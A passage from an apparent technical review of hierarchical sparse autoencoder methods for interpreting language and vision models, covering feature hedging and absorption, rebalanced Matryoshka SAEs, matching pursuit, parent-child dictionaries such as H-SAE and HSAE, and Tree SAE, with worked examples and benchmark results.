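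A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the clean one. In a toy model in *Feature Hedging*, the child appeared in 20% of the parent's cases, and the SAE had only one latent. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent includes a positive component of the second feature unless the sparsity penalty is strong. If they tend not to occur together, the component is negative, and a stronger penalty makes no difference.

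Hedging comes from reconstruction error and, unlike absorption, gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. The two also distort the parent latent's encoder in opposite ways. For example, hedging adds some of the elephant direction to the animal latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it.

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Absorption does not change the parent's decoder direction, so it should not affect the result. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. All of them showed some hedging, and it was far stronger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

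A related case study added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for such links. The "rel" latent seems to have been a parent feature that lost part of its child's direction when the child got its own latent.

Bussmann and colleagues' smallest inner dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong. However, the hedging measurements come from ordinary SAEs, so they are indirect evidence about the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE, whose latents also contribute to the larger reconstructions.

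### Rebalancing the levels

The remedy proposed in *Feature Hedging* is to give each level $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right),$$

where $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. Equal weights give the standard Matryoshka SAE, and zero weight on every inner level gives an ordinary one.

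In the elephant example, let the inner level have weight $\beta$ and the full dictionary weight 1. The full dictionary also pays for hedging. Its elephant latent can supply whatever is missing on elephants, but nothing removes the unwanted $c\,e$ on giraffes. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, the total error is

$$\beta\left[0.1\,(1-c)^2 + 0.2\,c^2\right] + 0.2\,c^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } c = \frac{\beta}{3\beta + 2}.$$

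Repeating the earlier calculation for absorption with this weight gives $\delta = \lambda(1+\beta)/(2\beta)$, up to a maximum of 1. For $\lambda = 0.1$, and calculating each distortion as if the other were absent, the trade-off looks like this:

| Inner weight $\beta$ | Elephant mixed into the animal latent ($c$) | Weakening of the animal latent on elephants ($\delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
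| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 (silent) |

No weight removes both distortions, but their opposite effects on the encoder can partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. This was an easy test, since the researchers started training from the correct solution to see how far the SAE would drift from it. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight suited all three. At the best weight, about 0.17, the parent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest.

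On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the weight of the next larger level. They trained ten SAEs for each multiple. SAEs with a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal improved at higher multiples, and the researchers could not explain why it disagreed with targeted probe perturbation, which is supposed to measure much the same thing.

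Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar change for a different reason. They weighted each level by the number of latents it added, which favours the full dictionary. In short training runs this closed the gap in downstream loss with BatchTopK, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. Using three levels instead of five had a similar effect. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further, but clearly worsened downstream loss and how well an automatic judge could label the latents. The right balance therefore depends on which score matters, and moderate rebalancing looks useful but not sufficient to solve the problem. *Feature Hedging* suggests that future work learn a separate weight for each latent.

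### Nesting the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also call their method a Matryoshka SAE, but they nest something else. They apply TopK to the same scores several times, with $k$ doubling from level to level, and add up the reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(k_i)} \rVert^2 .$$

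Here $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ uses the $k$ latents that score highest on that input, whatever their position in the dictionary. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small $k$. After training, the researchers can drop TopK and let every latent with a positive score fire.

This loss does not protect general latents from absorption. In the elephant example, with levels of one and two active latents, the correct code has an error of 1 at the first level, because one latent can supply only $a$ or $e$, and an error of 0 at the second. The absorbing code has a latent for $a + e$ and no error at either level. The nested levels therefore add to the incentive to absorb. The latent that comes first in this ordering is the one that explains most of a particular activation, which need not be the one for the more general concept.

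Zaigrajew and colleagues mainly wanted a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They tested the method on CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same vector space, using eight times as many latents as there are entries in a CLIP vector. The last column of the table follows from the share of silent latents.

| SAE | Silent latents | Variance left unexplained | Active latents per dimension |
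|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 95.0% | 17.2% | 0.4 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 90.0% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| Nested, more weight on small $k$ | 82.9% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Nested, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 64.9% | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 55.3% | 0.2% | 3.6 |

The nested SAEs clearly beat the ReLU SAEs, reaching a similar error with fewer active latents. They also had far fewer latents that never activated on the training set than the TopK SAEs did (4 and 22, against about 300). But they used more active latents than the activation has dimensions, and ordinary coordinates would reconstruct the vector perfectly with fewer numbers, so the low error is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. A version trained only with $k = 128$ and $k = 256$ is more informative. It was about as sparse as the smaller of two matching TopK SAEs and reconstructed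 about as well as the larger.

### Cheaper penalties for some latents

Another way to protect a parent latent is to penalize its activation less. The exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE), which Li and Ren introduce in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models through Geometric Regularization*, divides the dictionary into five groups and halves the sparsity penalty from one group to the next. Putting a latent in a group with a lower penalty reduces the total penalty most when the latent fires often, so general latents should tend to end up in those groups.

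The elephant example suggests how much this can help. Suppose that the penalty applies to the latents' values, that all directions have length 1, and that the animal latent pays a fraction $r$ of the elephant latent's rate. On an elephant, the intermediate codes then cost

$$r\,(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

in units of the elephant latent's rate, where the square root is the elephant latent's value. With equal rates, the cheapest code is full absorption. If the animal latent is one group cheaper, $r = 0.5$ and the best $\delta$ is 0.58, so the animal latent keeps firing at 42% of its proper value. Two groups apart, it keeps 74%. The graded penalty can therefore prevent complete silence without any inner reconstruction, but only for a parent and child that land in different groups.

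Li and Ren report less absorption, with reconstruction and sparse probing on a par with the best existing SAEs. They also argue that negative correlations between the groups confirm a hierarchy. If these are correlations between activations, they are odd evidence for a hierarchy, because a parent that fires whenever its child does should correlate positively with it.

### Picking latents one at a time

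All of these designs score every latent at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, and call the result MP-SAE. It starts with the residual $r$ equal to the activation, minus a bias, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the dot product of every decoder direction with $r$, and pick the latent $j$ with the highest.
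2. Add that dot product, $z = d_j \cdot r$, to the latent's value.
3. Subtract $z\,d_j$ from $r$, and continue with what is left.

If $d_j$ has length 1, the new residual is perpendicular to it, since $d_j \cdot (r - z\,d_j) = z - z = 0$. The next latent must therefore explain something the last one left over. The squared length of the residual also falls by $z^2$ at each step, so more steps never make the reconstruction worse.

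Step-by-step encoding is most useful when directions overlap. Suppose two breeds of dog have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the activation is $(2, 0)$, which contains only the first breed. An encoder that scores both latents at once by dot product gives them 2 and 1.6, so both may fire. Matching pursuit picks the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing to encode, so it stops.

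Costa and colleagues expect this overlap among siblings. In their account, parents and children have perpendicular directions, while concepts on the same level may resemble each other. They built synthetic data with this structure and varied the similarity between siblings. The data had 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each, for a total of 20. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption only in some runs, and in those runs they gave siblings negative components of each other. At sibling correlations of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered every direction and value exactly. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 it kept parents and children apart but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

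Hedging would explain the negative components in the Matryoshka SAEs. If the parent latent's direction contains a little of each of its three children's directions, the latent for one child has to subtract the small amounts of the other two that the parent adds.

The reason MP-SAE did so well is harder to identify, because the comparison changed more than the encoder. MP-SAE had no sparsity target. It kept adding latents until almost none of the activation was left, so using one latent for an elephant instead of two had no benefit. It was also the only design with tied weights, meaning each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that tying the weights is enough to remove absorption in toy models. The absorbing code needs an animal latent that encodes with $a - e$ but decodes to $a$, which tied weights don't allow.

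Matching pursuit alone would not ensure that the parent latent fires. If the dictionary contains a unit direction along $a + e$, an elephant's dot product with it is $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 1 for the animal direction. The algorithm picks the combined latent, which leaves a residual of zero, so the animal latent never fires. A limit on the number of steps would favor such a dictionary, just as TopK does.

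On activations from four image models, including CLIP, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other designs at similar sparsity. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions, but the directions it used together on a given input overlapped less. When Costa and colleagues allowed more active latents after training, MP-SAE's error kept falling, whereas the error of TopK SAEs could rise once the number exceeded the one used in training. On CLIP, standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and captions, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, so that later steps can find what the two have in common.

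The encoder must search the dictionary again for each latent it adds. It can't undo an early greedy choice of latent, though a later step can correct that latent's value. Costa and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly for flat or heavily entangled concepts, and they present it as a way to test assumptions about features rather than as a better general-purpose SAE. Their language experiments used a TinyStories model with about a million parameters. They reproduced the falling error and the pattern of overlap but did not measure absorption, so the evidence that matching pursuit remedies absorption still comes only from the synthetic tree.

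## Child dictionaries switched on by a parent latent

The designs described so far leave the user to work out which latents are parents of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built this relation into the SAE itself in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their H-SAE gives each general latent its own small dictionary of child latents and uses that dictionary only when the general latent fires. A "corgi" latent in the "dog" dictionary therefore cannot fire unless the "dog" latent does. The idea comes from a theory about the geometry of general and specific concepts in a language model's final layer.

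### The parent's vector plus a perpendicular part

A language model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's unembedding vector. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked what an "animal" vector must look like if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. It should not favour mammals over birds, because then it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The unembeddings of all animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and those of all other words must have a dot product of zero with it.

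Two dimensions are enough for an example. Take

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0), \qquad \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (2, 2), \qquad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, -2),$$

and suppose that every mammal word has the unembedding (2, 2), every bird word (2, −2) and every other word (0, 0). Adding the animal vector to the activation raises the scores of mammal and bird words by 4 each. Adding the mammal vector raises mammal words by 8 and leaves bird words where they were. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 2), and this extra part is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that the same relation holds whenever such vectors exist:

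$$\ell_{\text{child}} = \ell_{\text{parent}} + r, \qquad r \perp \ell_{\text{parent}} .$$

"Corgi" is "dog" plus a part, $r$, that means "corgi, given dog". The children of one parent differ only in $r$, and $n$ children span at most $n - 1$ dimensions around their common centre. A parent with few children therefore needs only a low-dimensional subspace for them.

Park and colleagues point out that this is awkward for ordinary SAEs. In the example, "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a dictionary with one direction for each has to separate two similar directions. The directions would be easier to separate if the dictionary instead held "animal" and the differences between it and narrower concepts such as "mammal".

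They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, estimating each category's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out words had roughly the predicted dot products with their category's vector, and random words had dot products near zero. Moving along the plant-to-animal direction raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the balance between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, so individual pairs of words did shift.

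Some of this pattern comes from the method. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whitening and high dimensionality are enough to explain the result. Suppose whitening has made the vectors for three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, mutually perpendicular with length 1, and we put these tokens in a made-up group. The group's vector is $(a+b+c)/3$. Its dot product with $a - (a+b+c)/3$ is $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$, whatever the tokens mean. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular, but the post found similar plots for nonsense categories and for random, untrained unembeddings.

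In reply, Park pointed to new controls in the paper's second version. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine similarity was far from zero, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the perpendicular pattern. Shuffling the unembeddings among the words preserved the pattern, as the critics would expect, but only when each child's words were a subset of its parent's. When the researchers estimated each vector from an independent 70% of its words, the pattern disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones.

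The controls are good evidence that the geometry depends on meaning, but the geometry may not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built word vectors using only the rule that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. These vectors showed nearly the same perpendicular pattern as Gemma's.

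An SAE can exploit the geometry regardless of where it comes from. The theory's bigger limitation is that it covers only the final layer, while researchers mostly train SAEs on earlier layers. It also requires concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore cannot handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player.

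### From parent to child and back

For an activation $x$, H-SAE (Muchane et al.) computes

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(P_j\, x) \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active parents. The steps are:

1. The top-level encoder scores all the parents, and TopK keeps the 32 highest. Each active parent $j$ adds its own direction, $z_j d_j$.
2. For each active parent, the matrix $P_j$ reduces the activation to a few numbers (four in the smaller version and eight in the larger).
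3. A small SAE scores that parent's children (16 or 64 of them) on these numbers and keeps only the highest.
4. The matrix $U_j$ turns the child's contribution back into a full-sized vector, and the SAE adds up all the contributions.

In the two-dimensional example, the parent's direction is (1, 0), $P$ reads off the second coordinate, and the two children have directions +1 and −1. For a mammal with activation (2, 2), the parent scores 2 and contributes (2, 0). The children score 2 and −2, so the SAE keeps the first child, which contributes (0, 2). The two contributions sum to (2, 2). For a bird, the same parent fires with the second child.

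The SAE keeps a single child on the assumption that the children are alternatives, like breeds of dog. The design otherwise follows the theory loosely. Nothing in training makes a child's contribution perpendicular to its parent's direction. In the theory, 16 alternatives would span 15 dimensions, but the children here share four. The SAE also keeps one child even if none fits, although that child's value can be close to zero.

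### What the loss rewards

Muchane and colleagues train the SAE on

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\, \Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \frac{\lVert ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED) \rVert_F}{m^2 - m} + \lambda_2 S ,$$

with $\beta = 0.1$. The second term is the error of the parents alone. Without it, parents could act as mere switches for their children and mean nothing themselves. In the third term, $E$ and $D$ are the parents' encoder and decoder matrices and $m$ is the number of parents. Each off-diagonal entry of $ED$ is the score that one parent would get from another parent's direction, and the penalty pushes these entries towards zero. The last term, $S$, is a small penalty on the latents' values at both levels. When Muchane and colleagues removed either penalty in small trials, they saw no obvious loss of interpretability, but they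 kept the orthogonality penalty because it leaves fewer latents permanently silent.

This design removes the main incentive for absorption. TopK limits only the number of active parents, so for an input about an elephant, the correct code uses one slot for "animal" and none for its "elephant" child. An absorbing code with a top-level "elephant" latent also uses one slot, so absorption doesn't free a slot for another latent.

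Some smaller incentives for absorption remain. A top-level latent with the direction $a + e$ reconstructs an elephant perfectly without any child, which lowers the second term of the loss. The orthogonality penalty also favours the absorbing encoder, $a - e$, because it is perpendicular to $a + e$. The scarcity of top-level latents is the main obstacle to absorption, since it forces most specific concepts to be children.

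Hedging may be harder to avoid. Suppose the "animal" latent has the direction $a + c\,e$, and it has one child for elephants and another for other animals. The elephant child can add the missing $(1 - c)\,e$ and the other child can remove the unwanted $c\,e$, so the full reconstruction is exact for any $c$. Apart from the small penalties, only the parents' own error then depends on $c$. As in the inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, this error is lowest when the parent represents the average animal. Muchane and colleagues did not test for hedging.

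### Why the children cost little

The SAE scores every parent on every input but computes children only for the 32 active parents. Gemma 2-2B has activations with 2,304 entries, so scoring about 16,000 parents takes roughly 37 million multiplications. With 16 children per parent and four-dimensional subspaces, computing the children takes about 0.6 million, or less than 2% of that, even though the SAE has more than 250,000 children. The SAE must still store the matrices $P_j$ and $U_j$ for every parent, and together they hold about four times as many numbers as the parents' encoder and decoder.

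### Results on a billion activations

Muchane and colleagues collected one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B by running the model on Wikipedia articles in English and 128 other languages. They compared their SAE with a flat (single-dictionary) TopK SAE trained on the same data. The flat SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the public Gemma Scope SAEs, so it was a fair baseline.

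The hierarchical SAE had lower reconstruction error and downstream loss than the flat SAE at every size. With 64 children per parent, it matched a flat SAE that needed about four times as much computation. This is a gain in efficiency but weaker evidence for hierarchy, because the flat SAE had 32 active latents, while the hierarchical one had 32 active parents and up to 32 active children. More active latents and parameters should reduce the error whether or not the children are special cases of their parents.

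On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than the flat one, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. The design probably helps less here than it would with dogs and corgis, because thousands of words start with S but a parent latent for S has room for only 16 or 64 children. Latents for particular words can therefore remain at the top level and absorb the letter there. Muchane and colleagues did not include a Matryoshka SAE, so the results don't show which approach reduces absorption more.

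The researchers also looked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for French and English full stops. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. Their measure counts the latents that appear in only one of the two versions being compared, so it runs from 0 (all eight shared) to 16 (none shared).

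| Languages | Differing latents, H-SAE (Muchane et al.) | Differing latents, flat SAE | Shared latents out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 8.4 | 9.8 | 3.8 against 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 8.2 | 9.6 | 3.9 against 3.2 |
| English and German | 9.4 | 10.9 | 3.3 against 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 against 4.4 |
| French and German | 7.3 | 9.0 | 4.3 against 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 7.5 | 9.3 | 4.3 against 3.4 |

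The gain is consistent but small, at less than one extra shared latent out of eight. Word order probably keeps the overlap low for both SAEs, since the last token of a German sentence may not correspond to the last token of the English one. The result suggests that the latents depend less on language, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, because a latent that merges several concepts would also fire in more languages.

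### Whether the children are special cases

None of these measurements tests whether a child's meaning is a special case of its parent's. Activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which its parent also fires, cannot test this either, because the architecture fixes coverage at 100%. The direct evidence is a set of examples that Muchane and colleagues selected, along with a public notebook of hundreds more.

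Some children are convincingly more specific than their parent. For example, a parent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". Other families are looser. A "marriage" parent has a child for divorce, which is not a kind of marriage, and a "Bay Area" parent has a child for Stanford, which is a place within it. One "airports" parent has children for American airports, the token "airport" and the size of airports. These families are useful for grouping related latents, but they are closer to topics than to a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. A later independent comparison found that the children of H-SAE (Muchane et al.) are not more specific than their parents.

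Muchane and colleagues did not run a control in which the same children are randomly assigned to parents, which would be the clearest way to separate the effect of hierarchy from that of extra capacity. If reconstruction and absorption were just as good with random parents, the semantic relation between parent and child would not explain the gains.

### Changing how the SAE measures error

Muchane and colleagues ran their smaller trials on Gemma 2-2B's unembeddings, where each vector belongs to a known token and a latent's meaning is easier to judge. They left out rare and meaningless tokens, which left 186,032, and trained SAEs with 2,048 parents, 32 children each and five active parents. They whitened the vectors first, as Park and colleagues had. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, minimising squared error on whitened vectors amounts to minimising

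$$(x - \hat{x})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \hat{x})$$

on the original ones. This non-Euclidean error gives directions with little variance as much weight as directions with a lot.

With whitening, the most active parent for "Chicago" responds to city names such as Toronto, Atlanta and Denver. Without it, one of the parents for "Chicago" responds to Italian month names, and most of the others respond to unrelated fragments of words. Muchane and colleagues conclude that a different reconstruction objective could "massively improve interpretability".

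This result is weaker than it looks, because it was judged by eye on a handful of tokens and the training settings were not tuned separately for the two versions. Whitening changes the scale of the data, so the same penalties and learning rate may have suited the unwhitened vectors badly. Even the whitened SAE produced some odd families. One example described as relevant is a parent for the word "pit" whose child responds to "python".

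The experiments on layer 20 used ordinary squared error, so they did not include whitening, the change that seemed to matter most on the unembeddings. It is unclear whether whitening would help at layer 20, since the argument for it applies to the final layer.

### Extensions to image concepts and data tables

Two 2026 methods extend the layered SAE, but neither was tested on a language model's activations. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces HiSAE, which is directly modelled on H-SAE (Muchane et al.). HiSAE keeps the rule that children fire only with their parent, but drops the projection into a subspace, so each child dictionary reads the whole input. It also activates 16 children per active parent instead of one, which suits concepts that can occur together. In principle, children could have children of their own, but Hill and colleagues stopped at two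 levels.

Hill and colleagues apply HiSAE to image classifiers that first predict labelled concepts, such as "contains fruit", and then use them to choose a class. The classifiers build on CLIP and represent each concept with an embedding, a short vector. HiSAE splits these embeddings into finer concepts without further labels, and Hill and colleagues then train a new classifier to predict these finer concepts.

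Only one of the five datasets, a synthetic set of kitchen images, has labels at both of the finer levels. On that dataset, the new classifier's average ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for variants such as red apples. These averages are somewhat inflated because they leave out discovered concepts that didn't match any label well enough. Correcting the classifier's discovered concepts by hand often improved its final answers, but some corrections made them worse, especially on the kitchen images.

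As with the nested SAEs on CLIP, HiSAE's sparsity does little to force a meaningful choice of latents, because the SAE can use 32 parents and 512 children at once to represent embeddings with only 16 entries.

*HH-SAE* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of hierarchy, which combines simpler patterns instead of dividing a general concept into specific ones. The SAE first passes the input through a narrow dense layer, which captures the common background, and subtracts the result. A sparse layer of 2,048 "atoms" describes what remains, and a second level of 128 "motifs" describes combinations of atoms.

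The inputs are tables of hospital records and card transactions, with no neural network to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained the SAE on web transactions and tested whether its latents helped detect fraud in mobile transactions. The dense layer alone reached an AUC of 0.873, and adding atoms raised it to 0.916. On the hospital records, where the task was to identify rare cardiovascular conditions, adding atoms raised the AUC from 0.613 to 0.631, with standard deviations of about 0.03. The motifs alone reached 0.538, barely above chance.

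## Learning which latent is whose parent

In H-SAE (Muchane et al.), each child keeps the same parent throughout training, regardless of what the two latents come to represent. Three methods from 2026 revise the parent-child links while the SAE trains. HSAE (Luo et al.) links similar latents across SAEs of different sizes. Tree SAE works within one dictionary and gives new parents to children that have stopped firing. The adaptive graph SAE lets a latent have more than one parent.

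### A tree across four SAEs

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats feature splitting as useful information. If a small SAE has a latent for punctuation and a larger one has latents for commas and full stops, the two SAEs already contain a hierarchy, missing only the links between latents. The paper's method, HSAE, trains four SAEs side by side on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the whole activation by itself. A latent's parent, if it has one, is in the next smaller SAE.

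In outline, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda_\ell S_\ell \Big) + \rho \sum_p \Big\lVert z_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum adds up the ordinary loss of each SAE $\ell$, including its sparsity penalty $S_\ell$. The second sum is the constraint that creates the hierarchy. It pushes the output of each parent $p$ towards the sum of the outputs of its children $C(p)$, with weight $\rho = 0.01$.

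Children in HSAE (Luo et al.) must therefore include their parent's content as well as their own, whereas a child in H-SAE (Muchane et al.) adds only what its parent lacks. An "elephant" latent in HSAE's larger SAE should then have the direction $a + e$ and not just $e$.

The constraint also encourages hedging. Suppose the parent has direction $a + c\,e$ and its two children are "elephant", with direction $a + e$, and "other animal", with direction $a$. If elephants appear in 10% of inputs and other animals in 20%, the average mismatch is $0.1\,(1-c)^2 + 0.2\,c^2$. This is the same expression as for the inner dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE, and it is lowest when the parent represents the average animal. A small SAE would hedge this way even without the constraint, so the constraint probably adds little harm.

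A second mechanism randomly replaces parents with their children during training. Each time an SAE reconstructs an activation, each parent's contribution has a 5% chance of being replaced by the sum of its children's contributions, so the children have to be able to substitute for their parent. The formula printed in the paper reverses this rate. It would replace parents 95% of the time and leave their own directions almost untrained. The paper's text describes 5% swaps, and Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used that rate when they reimplemented the method in *When Trees Are Not Enough*.

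The method updates the parent links every 5,000 training steps. Each latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder weights, except that the 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. Luo and colleagues also tried matching latents by decoder direction, or by how often they fire together, and got nearly the same results.

To test the links, they predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted how often the prediction was wrong. The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

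| Version | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, linked after training | 36.1 |
| Swapping only | 29.7 |
| Constraint only | 22.2 |
| Both (the full method) | 21.3 |
| Both, at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Both, every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Both, links frozen early in training | 24.2 |

The constraint accounts for most of the improvement, and swapping adds little once the constraint is applied. Leaving some latents out and continuing to revise the links both help. However, the measure is close to what the constraint trains for, so a large improvement was to be expected.

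Activation coverage is less encouraging. It rose from 66% for separately trained SAEs to 77%, so parents are still inactive nearly a quarter of the time their children fire. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, coverage was only 35%, compared with 31% for the separate SAEs. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the method falls short or some of the activations are not hierarchical.

Many of the families Luo et al. show are sensible. For example, a latent for references to time has one child for daily timescales and another for longer ones. The daily child has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. To check links in bulk, they gave the language model Qwen3-Max the top activating texts for 5,000 randomly chosen pairs of latents. It accepted more of the pairs from HSAE than from the separate SAEs. However, they only asked it whether the two latents had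 a parent-child relationship, without saying which was meant to be the parent, so a pair linked in the wrong direction could still pass.

### Less absorption, no better control

Luo and colleagues also scored each of the four SAEs separately on SAEBench. In each cell below, the first number is for HSAE (Luo et al.) and the second is for an ordinary SAE of the same size. Higher is better for every metric, because they report absorption as 1 minus the usual score. RAVEL tests whether an intervention on latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

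| Latents | Variance explained | Absorption | Label quality | RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 / 0.613 | 0.983 / 0.988 | 0.807 / 0.813 | 0.521 / 0.539 | 0.272 / 0.245 | 0.868 / 0.863 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.981 / 0.974 | 0.814 / 0.829 | 0.582 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.302 | 0.873 / 0.879 |
| 8,192 | 0.685 / 0.684 | 0.951 / 0.901 | 0.859 / 0.854 | 0.627 / 0.627 | 0.314 / 0.320 | 0.874 / 0.862 |
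| 16,384 | 0.710 / 0.712 | 0.922 / 0.844 | 0.869 / 0.861 | 0.654 / 0.661 | 0.324 / 0.338 | 0.873 / 0.855 |

At 16,384 latents, HSAE (Luo et al.) halves absorption, from 15.6% to 7.8%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It shows no such gain on the two tests that involve changing the activation. It scores slightly lower on RAVEL at three of the four sizes and ties at the other, and it scores lower on spurious correlation removal at three. The gaps are small and reported without error bars, so the hierarchy probably neither helps nor seriously hurts control.

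The method was not designed to reduce absorption, and it isn't obvious why it does. The constraint may partly explain it. Suppose the larger SAE has both an "animal" latent and an absorbing "elephant" latent. If both are children of the smaller SAE's animal latent, their outputs on an elephant add up to $a + e$ whether or not absorption occurs, so the constraint makes no difference. But if the elephant latent has a different parent, or none, the loss goes up when the "animal" child fails to fire on an elephant, because nothing matches its parent's output. The constraint would therefore discourage absorption only between latents that don't share a parent.

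### Why firing together is not enough

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can link unrelated latents as parent and child, even though it seems a natural test, since every corgi is a dog. One of the paper's latents responds to expressions of time. A latent for "Monday" is a reasonable child of it, but a latent that responds to politics also passes the coverage test.

Such errors arise most easily with latents that fire on almost everything. A latent active on 99% of tokens will cover about 99% of the firings of any latent unrelated to it. Cao and colleagues found a latent that fired very often and fully covered ten children, though it was barely related to any of them. A parent can also have high coverage because it fires weakly on texts outside its main concept. In a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues found a parent and child with 98% coverage and completely different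 meanings.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition, under which the parent has to help represent the child's concept. They train a linear probe to find the direction $d^*$ that best separates the inputs on which the child fires from the rest. The score of a pair is

$$\min\,(d_p \cdot d^*,\; d_c \cdot d^*),$$

where all directions have length 1. For elephants, $d^*$ is roughly $(a+e)/\sqrt{2}$. The animal direction $a$ and the elephant direction $e$ each have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. For the political latent, $d^*$ has almost nothing in common with the time direction, and the score is near zero. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues apply the condition as a ranking: the parent and the child must both be among the five latents, out of about 24,000, whose directions best match the probe.

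The reconstruction condition isn't enough either. A latent that fires on the tokens "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for the "Monday" latent better than the time latent did. It seems to represent number prefixes, as in "monochrome" and "polygon", and matches only because "Monday" begins with "Mon". Coverage is a reason to reject it, because a parent should also fire on most of the child's cases.

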